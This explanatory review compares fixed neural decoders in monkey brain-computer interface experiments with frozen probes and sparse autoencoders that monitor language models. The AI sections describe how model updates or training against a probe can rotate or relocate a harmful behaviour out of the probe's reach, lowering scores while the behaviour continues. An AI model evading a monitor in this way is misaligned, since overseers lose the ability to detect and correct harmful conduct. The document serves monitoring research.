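# Do fixed readouts stay meaningful when the system they read adapts? Evidence from brain-computer interfaces and AI interpretability

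## What a fixed readout is and how its meaning can be tested

A readout is a function that turns the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network into a number or label that people interpret. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons, and a readout called the decoder converts their firing into cursor movement, text or synthesized speech. In artificial intelligence, researchers read a language model's internal values with small classifiers (probes) or large dictionaries of learned features to detect, for example, a harmful request or a dishonest answer.

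Researchers fit a fixed readout once, using recordings of the system at that time, but the system keeps changing. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech interfaces, describes users who adapt their neural activity to the decoder, and decoders whose performance can degrade until someone recalibrates them. Developers fine-tune, compress and replace language models while a probe keeps its old weights. Sometimes the readout itself causes the change. Monkeys have practised with one unchanging decoder for nineteen days, and researchers have trained language models to lower a probe's score. Each case raises the question of whether a reading still means what it did when the readout was fitted.

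### Decoders and preferred directions

The simplest decoders are linear. A computer counts each neuron's spikes over a short interval, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

x = b₁ + a₁N₁ + a₂N₂ + …

y = b₂ + c₁N₁ + c₂N₂ + …

Here N₁ is the firing rate of the first neuron, and x and y are the cursor's coordinates. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) recorded activity in monkeys' motor cortex during ten minutes of ordinary arm movement and used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the shoulder and elbow angles. Each neuron had ten weights per joint, one for each of ten successive 100-millisecond intervals. The experimenters then restrained the arm and used the same formula to move the cursor.

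In that second stage, the monkey watches the cursor and corrects it, which closes a loop. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, point out that a decoder that predicts better on recorded data does not necessarily give better control, because the brain learns to work with whatever decoder it has.

Neuroscientists often describe a single motor neuron by its preferred direction. The neuron fires fastest when the arm moves that way, and its rate falls off with the cosine of the angle as the movement turns aside. A neuron with a mean rate of 20 spikes per second, a swing of 10 and an upward preferred direction fires at 30 for upward movements, 20 for sideways ones and 10 for downward ones. To estimate the direction, Ganguly and Carmena fitted the curve

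f(θ) = B₁ + B₂ sin θ + B₃ cos θ

to the firing rate f at each movement angle θ, and took the angle whose tangent is B₂/B₃.

When a fixed decoder controls a cursor, a neuron's measured tuning depends partly on the decoder, so it is risky to treat the neuron's preferred direction as its meaning. Lebedev (2017) showed why in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. Every spike from a neuron with weights (a, c) pushes the cursor in the direction (a, c), so the neuron's firing will correlate with cursor movement in that direction even if the firing is meaningless. Correlations between neurons also affect measured tuning. If one neuron has weights (1, 0), another has weights (0, 1), and they fire in lockstep, the cursor moves diagonally and both neurons appear to prefer 45 degrees, although no weight has changed.

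### Probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them layer by layer. At each layer it computes, for each token, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. This vector is the activation, h. A linear probe turns it into a score,

s = w·h + b,

which multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in w, sums the products and adds a constant b. The probe flags the text if s reaches a threshold T. To fit w and b, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and look for the weights that separate the two groups best.

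The threshold is a separate decision. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) chose a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The usual measure of a probe's quality, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

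A probe detects one property that a researcher named in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, supplies a long list of candidate properties without anyone naming them first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(E(h − p) + e))

ĥ = Dz + d

The encoder matrix E maps the activation h to a code z, which usually has many more entries than h. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values. The decoder matrix D (unrelated to the decoder of a brain-computer interface) then uses the remaining entries to build an approximation ĥ of h. Training adjusts E, D and the vectors p, e and d, which are the same for every activation, to keep the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Another version drops TopK and adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which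 pushes most of them to zero.

The entries of z, which researchers call features, have no names at first. To name one, researchers give a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer might be "Byzantine Empire". A language model then labels other texts for that concept, and the researchers measure how well the labels agree with the feature's values.

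So a label is a claim about one model at one time. It summarises an observed match between one column of numbers and one collection of texts. Fine-tuning changes the activations that E multiplies but leaves E and the label "Byzantine Empire" unchanged, so the old agreement score is no guarantee that the label still fits.

### Why many states give the same reading

A readout discards most of what it receives. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, illustrate this with two neurons that drive a cursor left or right. The decoder's weights pick out one direction in the plane of the two firing rates. Change along that direction, which neuroscientists call output-potent, moves the cursor. Change at right angles to it, in the output-null direction, does nothing. All output-null directions together make up the null space of the readout. In symbols, if w·n = 0 then

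w·(h + n) = w·h,

so adding n changes the state and leaves the reading alone.

Hennig and colleagues recorded 85 to 94 neural units in each of three monkeys and analyzed the ten dimensions that captured the most shared variation. Two of those dimensions moved the cursor, and the other eight, the null space, did not. For a single linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries, the null space makes up a far larger share, 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions.

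Hennig and colleagues found that output-null activity in the brain varied with the cursor command, whereas one might expect it to vary independently if it had no effect on the task. The link was close enough to predict the distribution of output-null activity from the output-potent activity. This coupling leaves the brain fewer ways to move a signal out of a decoder's range. Language models may or may not have a comparable coupling, and the arithmetic of a probe does not require one.

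An SAE also misses some changes in the activation, because each feature depends on only one direction and TopK sets every feature value below its cutoff to zero. But the reconstruction error gives some warning that a probe score alone does not, because activity that the dictionary cannot express adds to the error.

### One property and four changes

Suppose a model's activity has only two dimensions, and we want to detect whether the model is helping with a harmful request. The state is (1, 0) when it is helping and (0, 0) when it is not. The readout is w = (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5, so it uses only the first coordinate, and the second axis is its null space. At first, it classifies both states correctly. We then freeze the readout and change the system in one of four ways.

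| Change to the system | State, property absent | State, property present | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | Correct |
| Rotation by 75 degrees | (0, 0) | (0.26, 0.97) | 0 and 0.26 | Flags nothing |
| Relocation to the second axis | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | Flags nothing |
| Shift of every state by 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 0.6 and 1.6 | Flags everything |
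| The behaviour disappears | (0, 0) | Never occurs | 0 | Flags nothing, correctly |

After the rotation, the reading for "present" is cos 75° ≈ 0.26, which is below the threshold. It is still higher than the reading for "absent", so without noise, a new threshold of 0.13 would separate the two states. Real systems have noise, and the same amount of noise matters more when the gap between the two readings is only about a quarter of its original size. Relocation is the same rotation continued to 90 degrees, where both states read 0 and no threshold can separate them.

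The shift does not harm the ranking, so AUROC stays at 1, but the readout now flags every input. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would remove all the errors. Something similar happens in practice. When Shire and Kim froze probes and thresholds and replaced the underlying models with updated versions, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 of their main comparisons, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed the problem.

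Low readings alone can't distinguish rotation, relocation and disappearance. All three keep every reading below 0.5, but under rotation and relocation the model is still helping with harmful requests. A downward shift can also hide this behavior. If readings shift by −0.6, "present" reads 0.4 and goes unflagged. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this pattern in models trained against a frozen probe, where the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the boundary.

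The readout w = (1, 1) separates the original two states exactly as well as (1, 0) does, with readings of 0 and 1, and it still reads 1 after relocation. A better fit at the start would not have helped in choosing between them, because both fit the original data equally well. Ganguly and Carmena note that the same ambiguity occurs with real neurons. When the neurons' firing rates correlate, regression can yield two decoders with different weights that predict movement equally well.

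### Drift, re-encoding and real change

Drift is change in internal activity that training did not reward for its effect on the readout. In re-encoding, the property persists, but the activity that now carries it is not registered by the frozen readout. Relocation is the pure form of re-encoding, and rotation is a partial form. In a real change of behaviour, the property has disappeared or become rarer, so the low reading is correct.

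The same change can be both drift, which is defined by its cause, and re-encoding, which is defined by its outcome. Fine-tuning a model to write better customer emails might move "harmful request" onto the second axis, even though no one rewarded the move. The resulting coordinates would look the same if a training signal had pushed the property out of the probe's range, so telling the two cases apart requires the training record as well as the activations. Work on model updates often calls the practical problem staleness. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses the term for the risk that an updated model still encodes a safety distinction but the old probe no longer reads it reliably.

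### Four tests

The most direct test is whether the readout still does its job. For a decoder, that means checking whether the cursor reaches its targets. For a probe, it means using current labels to measure how often the frozen threshold flags harmful and harmless examples, and reporting those rates alongside AUROC, because the shift changes the rates but not AUROC. Poor performance alone does not identify the cause, though the ranking of examples helps to distinguish rotation from relocation. Researchers can always supply more harmful prompts if the property lies in the prompt, but if it is a behaviour of the model, a model that has stopped showing it provides no positive examples to score.

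Good performance is ambiguous too. Accurate control shows that the animal and the decoder work well together, but not that the neurons still relate to arm movement as they did when the decoder was fitted. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys achieved accurate control even with a decoder whose weights the experimenters had randomly shuffled among the neurons. In speech interfaces, a language model often helps turn neural signals into sentences. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn of a trade-off between the model's fluency and fidelity to the neural evidence, so a fluent sentence may depend little on the neural signals.

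A second test compares readings of the same input before and after the change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fits a probe on activations from the original model, freezes it, and uses it to score activations from the original and updated models on the same held-out prompts. The paper then compares the two AUROC values, which requires labels. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt requires no labels and would catch all four changes in the table, including the shift. There is no exact equivalent for brains, because an experimenter cannot give the motor cortex the same input twice. The closest substitute is a familiar movement repeated on different days.

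This comparison is so sensitive that scores can change for trivial reasons. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and compared optimized prompts with meaningless padding of the same length. Like the optimized prompts, the padding altered the activations and made old probes transfer worse, though it taught the model nothing. A changed score therefore shows that the state moved, but not that anything relevant to the task changed. The score can also stay the same when something relevant does change. In the example, a move from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely in the null space, so the readout returns 1 both times, whatever the second coordinate has come to represent.

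To tell whether the property was re-encoded or lost, researchers fit a new readout on the changed system. Duan found that retrained probes recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost after updates, and concluded that the signal had usually moved rather than vanished. Recovery was only partial in Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which gave models lists that paired names with tasks and used a probe to decode which task belonged to the name in question. Over a course of reinforcement learning, the frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but this does not show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information, because a linear probe with limited training data may miss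 information that is present in another form.

A fresh probe may also score lower because the test inputs carry less information about the target. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the share of variance that a probe explained in one target quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the test inputs came from a different distribution. The raw score can't distinguish a degraded model representation from less informative inputs, so a fair comparison needs the same inputs or an estimate of how well the target could be predicted from them.

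A successful fresh probe shows only that someone can extract the property, not that the model uses it. On trials where gpt-oss-20B gave the wrong answer, a separate probe still decoded the right one 73% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha add a constructed example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. Yet that score determines Z exactly, so a probe that reads it would be right on every one of the model's errors.

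Changing a model's activations gives better evidence that the model uses the information a readout finds in them. Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted the same model with reworded instructions or learned vectors, then took the difference between the late activations that two adaptations produced for the same example. Adding that difference to the activation under one adaptation closed 83% to 92% of the gap between the two adaptations' next-token predictions. In a separate trial, they added the average shift an adaptation had caused over many examples to the unadapted model's activations. This worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length.

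The last test checks behaviour without using internal activity. For a language model, a separate judge can grade the answers without seeing the probe's score. For a speech interface, the user can confirm or reject the sentence. In a cursor experiment, video and muscle recordings can show whether the animal was pushing against its restraints. Ganguly and Carmena made such recordings and reported that the arm did not move, but Lebedev objected that they had not presented results that would rule out muscle activity tuned to direction.

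Behavioural checks cover only the inputs that someone tries and the properties that show in behaviour. This is a serious limit for AI monitoring, which appeals to developers largely because a model might produce acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. A judge can also make mistakes, and it may agree with a probe because both track something else, such as topic.

The fresh readout and the behavioural check are most informative together. If the frozen readout no longer detects the property but a fresh one does and the behaviour persists, the model has re-encoded the property or the frozen readout's scores have shifted. If the fresh readout succeeds but the behaviour has stopped, the model may still represent the concept without acting on it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes a retrained model that answered a dangerous request with a harmless recipe,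 while a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". If the fresh readout and the behavioural check are both negative, a real change is the best explanation. The hardest result to interpret is a fresh readout that fails while the behaviour continues. The property may be encoded in another layer or in a form that no linear probe can separate, or the researchers may have had too few examples.

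## Monkeys that learned one unchanging decoder over weeks

Before 2009, experimenters who had monkeys steer a cursor with their neural activity usually refitted the decoder at the start of each session, and the neurons it used varied from day to day. The monkeys improved over weeks, but it was unclear whether they were remembering a skill or relearning the task each day. Ganguly and Carmena kept the neurons and the decoder's weights the same, in one case for 19 days, and tracked how the neurons' activity changed.

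### Practice with the same weights

The two macaques, P and R, each had 128 electrodes in primary motor cortex. The electrodes recorded 75 to 100 units a day, where a unit is a train of spikes that appears to come from a single neuron. Only a small group of units stayed recognisably the same for days or weeks. Ganguly and Carmena identified these by comparing spike shapes and the intervals between spikes across days, and used 15 from Monkey P and ten from Monkey R.

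On day 1, each monkey moved its arm to steer the cursor from the centre of a 14-centimetre circle to one of eight targets on the edge, and these movements provided the data for the decoder. From then on, the monkeys did the same task with the arm restrained and the decoder driving the cursor. A monkey started each trial by holding the cursor over the centre for about a quarter of a second. It then had ten seconds to reach the target, and got a drink if it succeeded. Chance explained little of this performance, because when the experimenters switched off the screen and let spontaneous neural activity move the cursor, a trial started only about once every two minutes, compared with three to ten times a minute when a monkey was working at the task.

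The cursor wandered at first, but Monkey P's accuracy rose from day to day until it levelled off after day 8, and Monkey R's levelled off after about day 3. The cursor's paths became more direct, and the average path to each target became more consistent from day to day. With practice, both monkeys were accurate within the first five minutes of a session, which suggests they weren't relearning the task every day. Monkey P also typically got more than 85% of trials right when the starting point varied, so it had learned more than a set of eight fixed movements.

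Ganguly and Carmena measured how fast each unit fired for each of the eight targets. They combined these tuning curves into a map of the ensemble and correlated the maps from different days to measure how similar they were. The maps changed a good deal at first and then stabilized as performance improved. From day 9 to day 19, 14 of Monkey P's 15 units showed no significant change in preferred direction. Some of those units may still have shifted, because correcting for multiple tests makes a change in any one unit harder to detect. But the method could detect shifts, since it showed significant changes in nine of 15 units when Monkey P later switched between two decoders.

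The units' depth of modulation changed as well as their preferred direction. This depth is the difference between a unit's highest and lowest firing rates across directions. It rose and stayed higher in 7 of Monkey P's 15 units and 5 of Monkey R's 10.

Ganguly and Carmena also tested whether the monkeys were using the whole ensemble or just a few units. After sessions with more than 95% accuracy, they dropped randomly chosen units from the decoder for ten minutes at a time. With three units gone, accuracy fell by more than half, and successful trials took 5.3 seconds on average instead of 2.5. Ganguly and Carmena concluded that the whole ensemble was involved. The test may exaggerate how widely control was spread, because deleting a unit also removes its average contribution to the cursor's position, which shifts the cursor everywhere on the screen unless someone corrects for it. The monkeys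 also had little time to compensate in ten minutes.

### A decoder that could not predict the arm

The weights in this first experiment came from real arm movement, so the monkeys started with a decoder that already related their neural activity to movement. To find out how much this mattered, Ganguly and Carmena fitted a decoder to a new ensemble of 41 units in Monkey P, then randomly shuffled the weights among the units, keeping each unit's set of ten together. The shuffled decoder could no longer reliably predict limb position during recorded arm movements.

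Monkey P learned to use it anyway. From day 3 to day 8, the monkey got 94% of trials right and took 2.5 seconds on average to reach the target, close to the 2.3 seconds it averaged over the 19 days with the intact decoder. The tuning map also became stable again.

So the shuffled decoder's failure on recorded data did not predict how well Monkey P could use it after a few days' practice. This result comes from one monkey, however, and later experiments found that some patterns of activity are much harder to learn than others.

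### Swapping the decoder

In the next experiments, Ganguly and Carmena took a decoder that a monkey had already mastered and temporarily replaced it with one fitted to a new session of arm movement. Each replacement lasted about 20 minutes and came at an unpredictable time, without a cue. The new decoder predicted arm movement about as well as the old one, but its weights were somewhat different. Performance dropped with the new decoder and recovered quickly when the old one was restored. This happened in both monkeys, on several days.

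Two regression decoders that fit arm movements equally well can move a cursor differently. Suppose the firing rates of two neurons, N₁ and N₂, are always equal while the arm moves. Then x = 2N₁ and x = N₁ + N₂ fit the data equally well. If the monkey learns, over a week of brain control, to raise N₁ to 10 while N₂ stays at 4, the first decoder gives 20 and the second gives 14. The decoders agree only when the two rates are equal, as they were during arm movement, and the cursor task doesn't require the monkey to keep them equal.

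In a further experiment, the monkeys got a newly fitted decoder every day and had an hour or two to adapt to it. Performance varied more from day to day, and the tuning map showed no sign of settling during the experiment. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Sedwick, 2009), a summary of the work for general readers, compares this to learning to ride a bicycle when every attempt is on a radically different one. This overstates the change. In one pair of decoders that Ganguly and Carmena describe in detail, only four of the 15 units had significantly different weights for the elbow, and seven of the 15 for the shoulder. Fitting a new decoder each day is more abrupt than the gradual updates of later adaptive decoders.

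That pair of decoders came from an experiment in which Monkey P, after 19 days of using the old decoder, practised with both every day for four days. This time the targets were blue under the old decoder and yellow under the new one, so the monkey could tell which was active. On the first day it did well with the old decoder but badly with the new one. By the fourth day it got 97.5% of trials right with one and 99% with the other, at nearly the same speed.

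Monkey P's units had a different tuning map under each decoder. Maps recorded under the old decoder still correlated at 0.86 with earlier maps from that decoder, while maps recorded under the new decoder correlated with those earlier maps at only 0.3. In principle, one set of firing patterns could have served both decoders, because the 15 units had to produce only four correct numbers at any moment, a shoulder angle and an elbow angle for each decoder.

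Later work suggests that the brain moves some way towards such a shared solution. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, trained three monkeys to control a cursor with about 90 neural units. Within one session, each monkey used a familiar decoder, learned a new one over several hundred trials and then returned to the familiar one. The researchers calculated how the activity from the two familiar-decoder periods would have moved the cursor under the new decoder. Activity from the second period would have made more progress towards the target than activity from the first, although the new decoder was off and the monkeys gained nothing from this improvement.

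The monkeys were still proficient with the familiar decoder because most of the change in their neural activity was in directions that did not affect its cursor. Monkey P did as well as ever when it returned to its old decoder, which showed that the skill had survived but not that the underlying activity was exactly the same. The correlation of 0.86 is consistent with some change.

### Lebedev's objections

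Lebedev found the behavioural results very convincing, but he criticised the account of what the neurons did because it relies on preferred directions, which the decoder's weights partly determine. This raises the question of how those directions could change while the weights stayed fixed.

One way is through correlations between neurons, which need not be as tight as in the earlier example of two neurons firing in lockstep. If neuron 1 has weights (a₁, c₁), neuron 2 has weights (a₂, c₂), and the second only partly follows the first, so that N₂ = KN₁ + noise, then the measured preferred direction of neuron 1 is

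(a₁ + Ka₂, c₁ + Kc₂).

With the weights from that example, (1, 0) and (0, 1), neuron 1 appears to prefer 0 degrees when K = 0. If K rises to 0.5, its apparent preferred direction becomes (1, 0.5), or about 27 degrees, although neuron 1 may be firing exactly as before.

Shifts in average firing rates may also have changed the direction in which a given spike pushed the cursor. The computer converted the decoder's joint angles into a position on the screen, and the direction in which a small bend of the elbow moves the hand depends on the angle of the shoulder. Mean rates changed significantly in eight of Monkey P's units and six of Monkey R's, mostly upwards.

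Under both explanations, the monkey's neural activity still changes, because neurons begin to fire together or to fire faster on average. Lebedev's argument is therefore compatible with adaptation, but it weakens the claim that the neurons adapted by each acquiring a new preferred direction.

He also objected to the time windows. Ganguly and Carmena's main analysis averaged each unit's firing over the first two seconds of a trial. The cursor followed a winding path early in training and a nearly straight one later, so a unit's average could change just because the path did. They had anticipated this, and ran a second analysis that compared firing with the cursor's actual direction in steps of 100 milliseconds. For the tuning curves they used the first 200 milliseconds of movement. But the decoder computed each position from a full second of firing, so this window covered only a fifth of the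 firing that drove the cursor.

The first analysis measured tuning to the target, which the experimenters chose independently of the decoder's weights, so meaningless firing would show no tuning to it. This protects the analysis from Lebedev's main objection but not from the problem of winding paths. The second analysis handles winding paths better, but it measures tuning to the cursor, which the weights partly control. Both analyses showed the map settling as performance improved, and because their weaknesses differ, this shared result is less likely to be an artefact.

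The evidence from days 9 to 19 is even stronger because the paths varied little from day to day by then. The decoder did not force the tuning to stay constant, since 15 units can produce the same two joint angles in many ways.

*Shifts in Estimated Preferred Directions During Simulated BMI Experiments With No Adaptation*, by Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2021), poses a harder challenge. They simulated a brain that estimates the cursor's position and speed, computes a command and corrects its errors. Fifty artificial neurons encoded these quantities with fixed weights. They fitted a decoder to simulated arm movement, switched to brain control and measured preferred directions before and after. In the units modelled on primary motor cortex, the estimates shifted by 60 degrees on average once the simulated arm stopped moving, compared with 68 degrees for real motor cortex units in an earlier experiment.

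The shifts arise partly because the decoder is imperfect, so the cursor's velocity differs from the velocity the neurons encode. Benyamini and Zacksenhouse saw such shifts in simulated motor cortex units even during arm movement. When they compared the same spikes with the decoder's output instead of the hand's velocity, the units' preferred directions shifted by 22 degrees on average.

This makes it harder to infer a change in the neurons from a difference between arm movement and brain control. It also weakens the evidence from the two distinct maps, because changing the decoder can shift the estimates by itself. It weakens the main experiment much less, since the decoder there stayed the same while the tuning changed over days. Benyamini and Zacksenhouse say that long-term adaptation may be needed to explain those changes. They add that the brain could be adapting its internal model, meaning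 its expectation of how the cursor will respond, while each neuron's own tuning stays the same.

Researchers can also look for adaptation without using preferred directions. In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* (2022), Zippi, You and colleagues, including Ganguly and Carmena, reanalyzed the 2009 recordings. They divided the trials into 15 blocks of 150, found the main patterns in which the units' activity rose and fell together, and compared these patterns between blocks on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

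With practice, the activity patterns moved steadily away from those of the first block, and the further they moved, the more trials the monkey got right. For the units in the decoder, this relationship accounted for 66% of the variance in Monkey P and 87% in Monkey R. Units outside the decoder also changed, but less. This calculation doesn't use the decoder's weights, so it avoids Lebedev's main objection. It only partly avoids the problem of the changing paths, because a monkey that makes fewer detours will also produce different patterns of activity.

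*Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Two monkeys practised a different decoding scheme for about a week, and their neurons' preferred directions changed in ways that suited it. But the monkeys did not reach high accuracy, and the result again depends partly on preferred directions.

There is good evidence that the monkeys' neural activity adapted to the fixed decoder and then became stable, but weaker evidence about what happened to individual neurons. Lebedev proposed measuring the preferred direction separately for each of the decoder's ten time steps and comparing the results with the weights. If the directions turned from step to step as the weights do, the monkey would be producing the kind of activity the decoder was designed for; if they stayed the same, it would be using some other strategy. Zippi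 and colleagues have made the recordings they analyzed public, which should help, but the comparison also needs the decoder's weights, which the 2009 paper does not list.

It is also unclear whether muscle activity helped the monkeys control the decoder. Ganguly and Carmena argue that movement cannot have been essential, because Monkey P learned a shuffled decoder that had no relation to arm movement. But a monkey could in principle learn to control a shuffled decoder by pressing against the restraint in some unusual pattern. In that case, the neurons would still have adapted to the decoder, but through a new movement.

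### What the readings came to mean

On day 1, the decoder's output was an estimate of the monkey's shoulder and elbow angles. Once brain control began, those angles no longer matched the monkey's real arm, because the arm was restrained while the decoder's output described a reaching movement. The output instead indicated where the monkey was trying to send the cursor, and it became more reliable over time. The shuffled decoder's output also came to indicate the monkey's goal, although it never gave a usable estimate of the arm's position.

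The old relation between neurons and arm movement did not disappear while Monkey P learned the shuffled decoder. The monkey also made ordinary arm movements every day, and Ganguly and Carmena show the tuning of nine of the 41 units during those movements over eight days. None of the nine changed its preferred direction significantly.

Ganguly, Carmena and two colleagues later reported in *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control* (2011) that learning brain control changed preferred directions both in neurons that fed the decoder and in neurons that did not. These changes were stable from day to day and coexisted with the network that controls the arm. In *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (2013), Orsborn and Carmena add that the monkeys could readily switch between arm and brain control, and that the neurons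 switched rapidly between two maps as the monkeys did so.

The relation that Ganguly and Carmena used to fit the decoder therefore held during arm movement but not during brain control. Testing the neurons in only one of these conditions would have missed the difference. Learning is one possible reason for it. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* (2018) lists other possible reasons, including the lack of sensation from a moving arm and the inactivity of the muscles. The simulations also show that imperfect decoding can add to the apparent change.

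Ganguly and Carmena chose units whose properties stayed constant, and they treated steady tuning during arm movement as a sign that they were still recording the same neurons. They might therefore have excluded units whose tuning to arm movement changed, so the stability they found during arm movement is weak evidence about how stable a typical motor neuron is. The selection does not explain the changes under brain control, where the tuning of these same units shifted for days before it settled.

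Practice made the monkey's goal easier to read from the cursor, so these changes were not re-encoding, which moves a signal out of a readout's reach. Nor were they drift, because the reward depended on how the monkey's activity affected the readout. The form of the reward helps explain why the goal became easier to read. A monkey got its drink only when the cursor reached a target the experimenters had chosen, and the target changed from trial to trial. If moving the cursor right had earned the drink on every trial, the monkey could have ignored the target and always moved right, and the experimenters could not have inferred from the cursor's position which target it had seen.

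## How far neural activity can change to suit a new decoder

Motor cortex adapts to some new decoders more readily than to others. Monkey P took only a few days to master one with shuffled weights. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested the limits of this adaptation by changing the decoder partway through a session. Their monkeys learned a new decoder within a few hundred trials if it could work with the combinations of firing that the neurons already produced, and made little or no progress if it could not.

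### The patterns a population normally produces

The firing rates of neurons in motor cortex don't vary independently. Some rise and fall together because the neurons share an input, and others change in opposite directions because one neuron indirectly inhibits the other. The activity of 90 neurons therefore stays close to a space with far fewer than 90 dimensions. Sadtler and colleagues call this space the intrinsic manifold.

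Four neurons are enough to show the idea. Measure each neuron's firing as a difference from its average, and suppose that neurons 1 and 2 always share one value, p, while neurons 3 and 4 share another, q. Every pattern the population produces then has the form (p, p, q, q). These patterns fill a two-dimensional plane inside the four-dimensional space of conceivable patterns, and that plane is the intrinsic manifold. A simple decoder might average each pair:

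x = (N₁ + N₂)/2

y = (N₃ + N₄)/2

The monkey moves the cursor right by raising p and up by raising q.

To find the manifold in real recordings, Sadtler and colleagues used factor analysis, which describes the activity u of all the recorded units as

u = Λz + noise.

Here z is a short list of numbers, called factors, that the whole population shares. The matrix Λ holds each unit's response to each factor, and the noise is independent from unit to unit. The manifold is the set of all patterns that Λz can produce. Sadtler and colleagues used ten factors every day, though their best estimate of the right number averaged 9.8 and ranged from 4 to 16. They make no claim about the true dimensionality of motor cortex, which probably depends on what the animal is doing.

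### Decoders inside and outside the manifold

The decoder first estimated the ten factors from 85 to 91 units, then turned the factors into a cursor velocity. The researchers shuffled the factors between these two steps to make a new decoder that stayed inside the manifold. They shuffled the units before the first step to make one that lay outside it.

In the four-neuron example, shuffling the factors gives x = q and y = p. The monkey can cope by raising q whenever it wants to go right, which it already knows how to do. Shuffling the units is harder to deal with. If neurons 2 and 3 trade places, the decoder becomes

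x = (N₁ + N₃)/2

y = (N₂ + N₄)/2

and for any pattern (p, p, q, q) both coordinates equal (p + q)/2, so the cursor can only move along a diagonal. To send it straight to the right, the monkey has to raise neurons 1 and 3 without neurons 2 and 4, which means splitting up both pairs. The decoders in the experiment were less extreme than this, because the researchers avoided any that looked too difficult to use or so easy that the monkey would have nothing to learn.

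Each day began with about 80 trials to calibrate the original decoder. Monkey J then used it for 400 trials, switched to a new decoder for 600, and went back to the original for 200. For monkey L, these blocks were 250, 400 and 200 trials. The monkeys received no cue about which kind of change was coming. The analysis covered 42 sessions with decoders inside the manifold and 54 with decoders outside it.

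Both kinds of change hurt performance at first. The researchers scored recovery on a scale where 0 meant no learning and 1 meant a full return to the original success rate and speed. Both monkeys regained proficient control with decoders inside the manifold, but their performance generally stayed poor with decoders outside it. When the original decoder was restored, performance dipped briefly after sessions with decoders inside the manifold but not after sessions with decoders outside it, as one would expect if the monkeys had learned something only in the first case and then had to undo it.

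Sadtler and colleagues checked whether decoders outside the manifold were harder to learn for reasons unrelated to the manifold. Both kinds of decoder initially impaired performance by similar amounts, lay at similar angles to the original decoder and required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual units. For Monkey J, the outside decoders shuffled 39 units on average, while the inside decoders shuffled ten factors, so the outside decoders gave the monkey a larger space to search for a solution. For Monkey L, the researchers removed this difference by shuffling the units in ten groups, which gave both kinds 3,628,800 possible arrangements, but the gap in learning remained.

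The experiment can't show that the outside decoders were unlearnable, because a monkey got only a few hundred trials with each. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that practice over several days might help, and cited Ganguly and Carmena's experiment.

### Old patterns for new intentions

In 2018, members of the same group examined how neural activity had changed when a monkey learned to use a new decoder inside the manifold. They analyzed 48 sessions from three monkeys, comparing the last 50 trials using the original decoder with the 50 best trials using the new one. They defined a monkey's "neural repertoire" as the full set of activity patterns it produced across all the directions it tried to move in.

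The researchers considered three main ways a monkey might improve. In realignment, the monkey produces whatever patterns work best with the new decoder, including patterns it has never used before. In rescaling, it tries to restore each factor's old influence on the cursor. Suppose the new decoder halves the push from factor 1 and doubles the push from factor 2. A monkey that rescales will vary factor 1 more and factor 2 less, much as people make larger or smaller arm movements when a computer mouse's sensitivity changes. A monkey that realigns will do the opposite, because factor 2 now moves the cursor further. In reassociation, the monkey keeps the same repertoire of patterns but uses them for different movements.

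The researchers calculated the best performance possible under each hypothesis, given realistic firing rates and noise, and compared the predictions with the recordings.

| Hypothesis | Repertoire after learning | Factors that now push the cursor harder | Predicted control of the new decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | Expands along the new decoder's directions | Vary more | Much faster than the monkeys achieved |
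| Rescaling | Expands along the old decoder's directions | Vary less | Slightly faster than the monkeys achieved |
| Reassociation | Stays the same | Vary as before | About as fast as the monkeys achieved |

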